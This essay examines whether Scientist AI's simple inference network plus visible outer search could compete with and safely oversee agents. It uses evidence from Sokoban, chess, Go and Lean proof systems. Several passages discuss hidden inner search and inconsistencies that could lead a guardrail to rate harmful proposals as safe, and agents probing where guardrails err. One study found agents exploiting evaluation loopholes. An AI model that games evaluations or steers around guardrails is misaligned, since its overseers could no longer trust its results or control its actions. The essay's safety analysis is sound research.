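In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how the game works. They trained simple classifiers to find plans in the network's activations and watched the plans form. When they altered a plan, the agent's behavior changed.

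The plans appeared at the same stage of training at which the agent began to play better when given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning. The learned procedure closely resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Of the networks discussed here, this one is the clearest case of goal-directed search. But it was rewarded during training for solving puzzles, and consequence invariance rules out that kind of reward for Scientist AI's inference network.

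Language models are closer to an inference network, since they are trained mostly to predict text. In 2025, Anthropic reported signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming couplets. Candidate rhyme words became active inside the model before it began the second line, and suppressing the chosen word made it write a line with a different ending. This is a short plan with more than one option. However, the model had further training after text prediction, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

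Researchers know much less about planning in larger models. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) describes a "substantial gap" between explaining a behaviour in a small model such as GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced ones. Interventions like those in the chess study give strong causal evidence but take a lot of computation, and the faster methods are less exact. For now, developers who found no search in a large inference network could not be confident that there was none.

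### Does gradient descent favour search?

According to the compression argument, search is a compact way to handle many different cases, so training should tend to find it. Critics reply that a short program can still need a lot of computation. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average for 20 items. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on every pass, so any arithmetic used to try out candidates can't be used to make a better direct guess.

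Chess shows how tight this limit is. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 22 billion possible sequences of seven moves. One pass through the Leela network takes roughly 7 billion multiplications (109 million weights applied to 64 squares), which is less than one per sequence. If the network looks seven moves ahead, it must rely on learned rules of thumb to pick out a few promising lines.

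Those who expect networks to learn search see this as a description of efficient search. People new to a type of logic puzzle try moves and undo them. With practice they see more of the solution at once, but they go back to trying moves when the puzzles get harder. On this view, search comes in degrees, and a capable network would combine learned rules of thumb with a little search. It would also keep some general method for problems its rules of thumb don't cover, since nobody could have invented the steam engine from rules of thumb about earlier machines.

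Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Some use "search" only for methods that evaluate many candidates, while others include any general procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns a good solution. How much a search can change the answer matters for safety. Picking the best of 32 candidates provides only five bits of selection. Even with a slightly wrong criterion, the search can only choose among the 32 options that the rest of the network proposed. A search this small would be much less dangerous than a programmed search over millions of options, unless the proposals were biased or the same small error recurred in thousands of answers.

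A small search is more worthwhile when checking an answer takes little computation. Suppose a network that uses all its computation on one direct guess is right 60% of the time. It could instead make ten quick guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, and check each one. If checking takes almost no computation, it finds the right answer 65% of the time. If checking uses half the computation, it can make only five guesses and succeeds 41% of the time. This suggests that training should favour search for puzzles, codes and short proofs, where answers are much easier to check than to find. It should favour search less for questions such as whether a drug will raise blood pressure, where the network has nothing to check a guess against.

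The Scientist AI proposal's argument from limited computing power counts only against searches that don't improve predictions. The proposal also argues that including an agent's instructions would make a theory longer and therefore less probable. But that penalty applies to theories the world model writes out, and ordinary training doesn't penalize the network for the length of the procedure its weights contain.

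In addition to their argument about coordinated errors, Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest that a harmful inner optimizer might reveal its aims in explanations that people can audit. This would not help when the network answers directly, without an explanation.

In the appendix to the same paper, Bengio and colleagues ask more precisely whether anything visible to training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, helps predict which networks are dangerous among those with similar training error. If it does, training could accidentally favour the dangerous ones. Hidden search could plausibly cause this. If networks that search learn faster and are also more likely to make coordinated errors, training would increase the share of dangerous networks without rewarding harm. The researchers propose testing for such correlations with stand-ins for the dangerous networks, but they don't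 report any results.

### A network trained only to predict

A network trained only to predict may still learn to plan. The Leela network learned to look ahead because it was trained to predict the results of a search. Training would also favor planning to some extent when an inference network has to predict what a chess player, a company or another AI will do. Its other training data, such as measurements of molecules or weather records, don't come from a search. Predicting them may still take long calculations, but there is less reason for those calculations to involve comparing options.

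Even when the network models someone's planning, the goal belongs to the person or system it is predicting. The Leela network always receives the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so it looks for good moves for White on one turn and for Black on the next, with no lasting preference for either side. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. To have a goal of its own, an inference network would have to favour the same outcome across many questions, whoever they were about.

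The experiments described here found no such goal in a network trained only to predict, but none of them looked for one in a large general-purpose predictor. A more immediate concern is that the network could use its model of a planner in the wrong place. For example, when asked whether an agent's proposal is harmful, it might partly predict what the agent would say about the proposal. The 2026 design tries to prevent this by separating claims from facts in the training data, but the network would also have to keep them separate, and nobody can yet fully read the algorithms it learns.

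## Could search carried out in the open make up for a weak network?

Nobody can yet fully read the algorithms a network learns, so developers could keep each pass through the network simple and move the deliberation outside it, into written statements and ordinary code. The network would then judge only one small step at a time. Bengio and colleagues designed the 2026 version of Scientist AI to work partly this way, but with an ordinary network in mind rather than a kernel-like one.

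### Reasoning in written steps

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will raise blood pressure. The network can answer in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of answer as fast and intuitive but potentially incoherent, and brittle on unfamiliar questions. Or the Explainer can first propose an intermediate statement for the network to evaluate, such as "the drug narrows blood vessels". Suppose the network gives this statement a probability of 70%, and puts the chance of raised blood pressure at 80% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%.

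When there are many statements, there are too many combinations to add up, so the system samples them. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements and, optionally, how they depend on one another. The system uses the network's probabilities to decide at random which statements to treat as true, and the network answers the question given those choices. The system repeats this and averages the answers. In the drug example, each sample gives either 80% or 10%, and an average over 100 samples is typically off by about three percentage points. More samples reduce this error but don't correct the network's probabilities. If the network wrongly gives the intermediate statement a probability of 30%, the average approaches 31% as the system draws more samples.

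Written steps could still help a kernel-like network a great deal. In the theories described earlier, a label depends on whether an odd number of ten named inputs, out of 1,000, are on. Many kernels would need more than 10²³ examples to learn to apply such theories in one pass. The Explainer could instead propose a chain of statements: an odd number of the first two named inputs are on, an odd number of the first three are on, and so on. To judge each statement, the network only has to combine whether the previous one is true with whether one more input is on. If the Scaffold shows the network just those two facts, it has four cases to learn.

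The Scaffold can also run programs, so the network doesn't have to do the search itself. In the example of the plants with 50 genetic variants, a program could test all 230,300 sets of four variants against the records of 30 plants. That takes about seven million simple checks, which a laptop can do in about a second, and it would almost certainly find the right set. But a person or the Explainer first has to suggest that the trait might depend on whether a plant has an odd number of some set of four variants.

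Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it reduces the error on the current question and its result enters the network only as information to reason from. New documents must go through the same rewriting as the training data. If a learned component chooses the tool calls, its training must reward accuracy and not effects on the world. Every choice the Scaffold makes must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

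### The Explainer is a network too

The Explainer is also a learned network, so hidden search could occur there too. A kernel-like Explainer would tend to propose statements like those that helped with similar questions, which is least useful when a problem needs a new idea. An Explainer that learns its own features might have better ideas, but it might also generate options internally and compare them by a criterion nobody can read.

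The design limits the damage by letting the Explainer only propose statements, while the inference network estimates how likely they are to be true. If the network's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the choice of statements would affect how many samples the system needs but not the answer it converges to. A weak network is unlikely to be that consistent. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the drug makes the kidneys retain salt" instead. The network gives this statement a 40% probability, and puts the chance of raised blood pressure at 60% if the statement is true and 20% if it is false. The answer to the same question is now 36% instead of 59%.

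A hidden search in the Explainer could exploit inconsistencies in the inference network, for instance by favouring statements that make a harmful proposal look safe. Training penalizes these inconsistencies, so manipulation should become harder as the network improves. Pairing a simple inference network with a powerful Explainer therefore puts the most trust in the network, which is the least reliable component. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in the written statements.

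### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Go offers an unusually clean measurement of what outer search adds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that combines a network with a programmed tree search. For each position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search repeatedly follows a line of play, preferring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there.

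With five seconds of thinking time per move, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the gap means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion using search.

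The quality of the network mattered a great deal even with search. When Silver and colleagues kept the search and changed only the network's architecture, each of two improvements added about 600 points. Much of the network's strength also came from search, because it was trained largely to predict the moves that the search had chosen. And Go suits outer search very well, because the program can determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end of a game.

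### What a chain of 20 steps costs

Scientific arguments are chains of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the conclusion. If a model gets each of r steps right with probability q, the whole chain is right with probability qʳ, the formula that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses for long reasoning tasks. The same paper estimates that k attempts take roughly k times the work of proposing and checking one, plus the work of organizing them.

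Suppose an argument has 20 steps. With q = 0.9, a complete chain is right about 12% of the time, so the system needs about 8 attempts on average. With q = 0.5, it needs about a million. That is the cost if the system can check only the finished chain. If it can check every step before going on to the next, it has to repeat only the steps that fail, and the cost is far lower:

| Chance that each step is right | Complete chains needed, checking only the end | Single steps needed, checking each one |
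|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 200 |

When only the final result can be checked, outer search can make a good network much more capable, but it can't make up for a weak one. The much better results for a weak network in the last column assume a check that recognizes the right next step. Most exact checks establish only that a step is valid, and many valid steps in a proof lead nowhere. If only half of the valid steps are useful, a 20-step proof again takes about a million attempts.

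### What proof checkers add

Mathematics has the best exact checks outside games. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model from Google, on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose median score that year was 2 out of 120. Asked for complete Lean proofs, the model on its own solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. With the LEAP system around it, the same model solved all 12 within two runs.

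LEAP first asks the model for an informal proof, has it translate the proof into Lean and returns any error messages. If the model still has no valid proof, it proposes lemmas, which are smaller results that would together imply the theorem. Lean checks that the lemmas do imply the theorem, and LEAP then works on each one the same way. It stores proved lemmas so that other branches of the search can reuse them. On a set of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, LEAP solved 56.7%, compared with 40.0% without this sharing and 3.3% for the model alone.

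Kung and colleagues attribute the model's failures to the difficulty of writing a long Lean proof without a mistake, since such models are already good at informal mathematics. LEAP therefore mostly made up for unreliability in a network that had the necessary ideas. They also tested the error messages alone on a set of 30 easier problems. Gemini solved 20.0% of them with 128 separate attempts and 36.6% with one attempt revised up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialist model for Lean, fell from 10.0% to 6.6% under the same change. The two settings use different amounts of computation, but the specialist clearly benefited little from the feedback. A kernel-like network might well have the same trouble, because using an error message requires working out what went wrong.

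Checking each part separately also makes very long proofs possible. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned a research paper into 8,513 lines of Lean containing 111 lemmas and theorems. If a model got each one right nine times in ten and could check only the finished work, it would need to write the whole work about 120,000 times. If it could check each lemma and theorem separately and redo only the failures, it would need to write about 123 of them.

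Lean doesn't check whether a lemma is helpful, so LEAP uses a language model to review each proposed set of lemmas. When Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer, the system failed on the hardest Putnam problem in all eight runs. In one case, it broke a goal into lemmas, one of which restated the goal, and repeated this until it ran out of budget, even though every step was valid. So even in mathematics, the search depends on a network's judgement of what is worth trying.

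### When the network has to judge the steps

In most of science no program can decide whether a step is right, but a program can still do some exact checks. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) first uses a program to reject steps that break formal rules, and then has a neural network score the rest. In a question about a drug, the program could confirm that the arithmetic is right and the units match. Under this design, the inference network would still have to judge whether a sufficient dose reaches the kidneys.

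An underconfident verifier can reject correct arguments. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a chain of reasoning by multiplying the estimated probability that each step is right, given that the earlier ones are. A correct argument of 20 steps that each score 95% scores only 36% overall. If every step is unlike a kernel-like network's training data and the network gives each one 50%, the same argument scores about one in a million.

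Accepting bad arguments is a bigger problem, and more searching makes it worse. Suppose the judge accepts every correct chain and 1% of the wrong ones. If a chain has 20 steps and each is right with probability 0.9, about 93% of the accepted chains are correct. If each step is right with probability 0.5, only about one accepted chain in 10,000 is correct. The system would accept a chain after about 100 attempts, long before it was likely to produce a correct one.

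Better checking can't supply ideas that the proposer lacks. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) found that the model's ability to propose correct steps limited performance on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics benchmark. In Scientist AI, a weak Explainer would produce few explanations worth evaluating, and a weak inference network would evaluate them poorly.

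### Is visible search safer?

Outer search has advantages for safety. The code sets the search's goal and the maximum number of options it may try, and the Scaffold can record every statement and score. An engineer can lower the limit or stop the search, which nobody knows how to do reliably with a search inside the weights.

Any search for the highest score will still tend to find the network's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 explanations each have a true probability of 10%, and the network's estimates have random errors of about three percentage points. The average estimate stays close to 10%, but the highest is likely to be about 20%. Scientist AI avoids this problem when it answers a question by averaging over samples, but the problem returns whenever the Scaffold picks the best option, for example when it chooses an action that seems likely to achieve a goal at low risk.

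This kind of optimization already causes trouble in research agents. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 AI agents' solutions to problems in AI research and development. Sixteen solutions exploited loopholes in the evaluation, more than five times as many as were judged novel. The instructions and the scoring were in the open, but the agents still found ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted.

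Bengio discussed the same risk in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. A separately trained agent could learn where a guardrail makes mistakes and steer its proposals there. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest with an imperfect guardrail hopeless. He would instead train one network both to choose actions and to predict harm, and keep it from optimizing where its harm estimates are uncertain. This requires the network's uncertainty to be high wherever those estimates are unreliable. A Gaussian process can report high uncertainty far from its data, but as the earlier two-point example showed, a kernel method can also be wrong close to its data while reporting low uncertainty.

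Many small risks can also add up over a long search. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 or more, and the Scaffold takes 100 actions that each raise them by 0.05. Every action passes, but if the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable steps could combine in this way and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment.

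People may also fail to understand a search that they can see. The essay *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher who received an AI-written proof for a problem they had posed. They had trouble finding the intuition behind the proof, although it was in their own field, and repeated AI checks found no faults. They eventually decided it would be easiest to prove the result themselves. The Explainer's statements should be more readable than a technical proof, but a hard question might need thousands of them.

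Finally, search carried out in the open can end up hidden inside the network. Running the Explainer and the network hundreds of times per question takes a lot of compute, so developers would want to train the network to give the same answers in one pass. AlphaGo Zero's developers did this with their tree search, and the chess network that learned to look ahead was trained in a similar way. A kernel-like network would avoid this problem because it could copy the answers but not learn the procedure that produced them.

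### Can a system that doesn't act compete?

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that passive prediction can match an agent that explores. In the earlier example, A and B rise and fall together. More records of the same kind may never show which causes the other, but an experiment that raises A could settle it quickly. Reinforcement learning lets an AI try things and learn from the results. The critics say that if a safety-minded laboratory gives that up, laboratories that keep it will pull ahead.

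Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the Scaffold's code can act instead of the network. Either could raise A, and the network would then reason from the result. Its training data would also contain many experiments that other people and systems have run.

The system could also choose experiments by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment that succeeds 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. An experiment with success rates of 60% and 40% provides only about 0.03 bits. The Scaffold would choose the first experiment if the guardrail allowed it. But if a weak network can't derive what the theories predict and assigns every outcome a probability of 50%, no experiment appears informative, and the Scaffold has no basis for choosing.

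This answers the claim that a network has to act to learn about causes, but it doesn't show that the system would match an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which gets practice at correcting its own mistakes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until they had extra training. In response, Bengio proposes training the network on records of what many agents did and what happened next. The network would need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations. Consequence invariance rules out the more direct method of rewarding the network for the results of its own actions.

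Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as current models, and thinks its structured reasoning might even make it more capable, but no large-scale version exists to test this. He also said that an agent built on Scientist AI would need computing power close to that of the leading models, which LawZero can't afford. These expectations assume the use of "transformers, whatever works best". A kernel-like network would start out weaker, and outer search wouldn't close the gap because competitors can use it too. If a task has 20 steps and only the final result can be checked, a kernel-like network that gets each step right with probability 0.7 needs about 150 times as many attempts as a competitor's network that does so with probability 0.9.

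### What research agents achieve in 2026

The competition is strong, above all in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain but deep. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked and simplified the proof. Gowers judged the proof to meet the standard of the strongest journals, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

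In June, 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten research problems for a project called First Proof. Seven of the problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). OpenAI then announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Simon Willison (2026) puts the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account that the model found the arguments first and formalized them in Lean afterwards. Lean seems to have confirmed the results more than it guided the search, so much of the credit belongs to the model.

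Agents have also had some success in experimental work on computers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested whether Station, a decentralized system of agents, and several other systems could rediscover the main findings of existing papers and support them with experiments. The tests covered 50 research runs and more than 3,400 hours of experiments. In more exploratory tasks, some of Station's findings matched work released after the models' training data ended, so the agents can't have remembered them.

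Other studies find little originality. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas in 155 areas with papers by human authors, and found that the ideas did not substantially extend the range of what scientists explore. *Beyond Final Scores* likewise found that agents mostly combine established techniques. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) blame training text that omits practical laboratory knowledge and most records of failure, training on human preferences, which pushes answers towards consensus, and the lack of feedback from physical experiments in most benchmarks.

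The mathematical results show that AI can produce something new. But people had already posed the problems, and in mathematics experts or Lean can determine whether an answer is right. The studies of research ideas measure something harder to check. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) points out that such evaluations depend heavily on language models as judges, which also makes their findings less certain.

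These criticisms don't favour Scientist AI over agents. It would learn from much the same text, though without the training on human preferences that Bisht and colleagues blame for consensus answers. Their recommendation to use scientific simulations as checks during training would suit Scientist AI well. But all the successes above came from networks that learn their own features, so they don't show what outer search could do for a kernel-like network.

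### Which uses it suits

Speeding up science is the best match for a simple network with outer search, because human scientists check the work and the system can concentrate on questions where programs do much of the checking. A kernel-like network could fit measurements or rank candidate molecules while the Scaffold runs simulations and proof checkers. The main limit is the cost of failed attempts, since a laboratory can pay to test eight candidate compounds but not a million.

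A guardrail has less time to search and fewer ways to check results exactly. If it averages 100 samples with 20 statements each, it needs about 2,000 network calls per action it reviews. For a software agent, the Scaffold could run the proposed code in an isolated copy of the system and record what happens. It can't do the same with a persuasive email or a business plan, so the network has to predict the effects. The agent under review can also use outer search, probably with a stronger network.

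In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specializes in predicting harm. Specialization might allow a smaller network, but it doesn't make a kernel-like one adequate, because the guardrail still has to understand unfamiliar plans. *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* also proposes screening the inputs to an untrusted agent. A simple network could be more useful there, since many dangerous requests resemble earlier ones.

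Designing safer AI is the task least suited to outer search. Lean can check a proof that a program never sends data to an outside address, but it can't determine whether that property is enough to make an agent safe. Researchers would need the network to judge that, with few past cases for comparison. Outer search could produce many designs that satisfy every listed property, and some might still contain a back door because nobody had thought to list the property that would exclude it.
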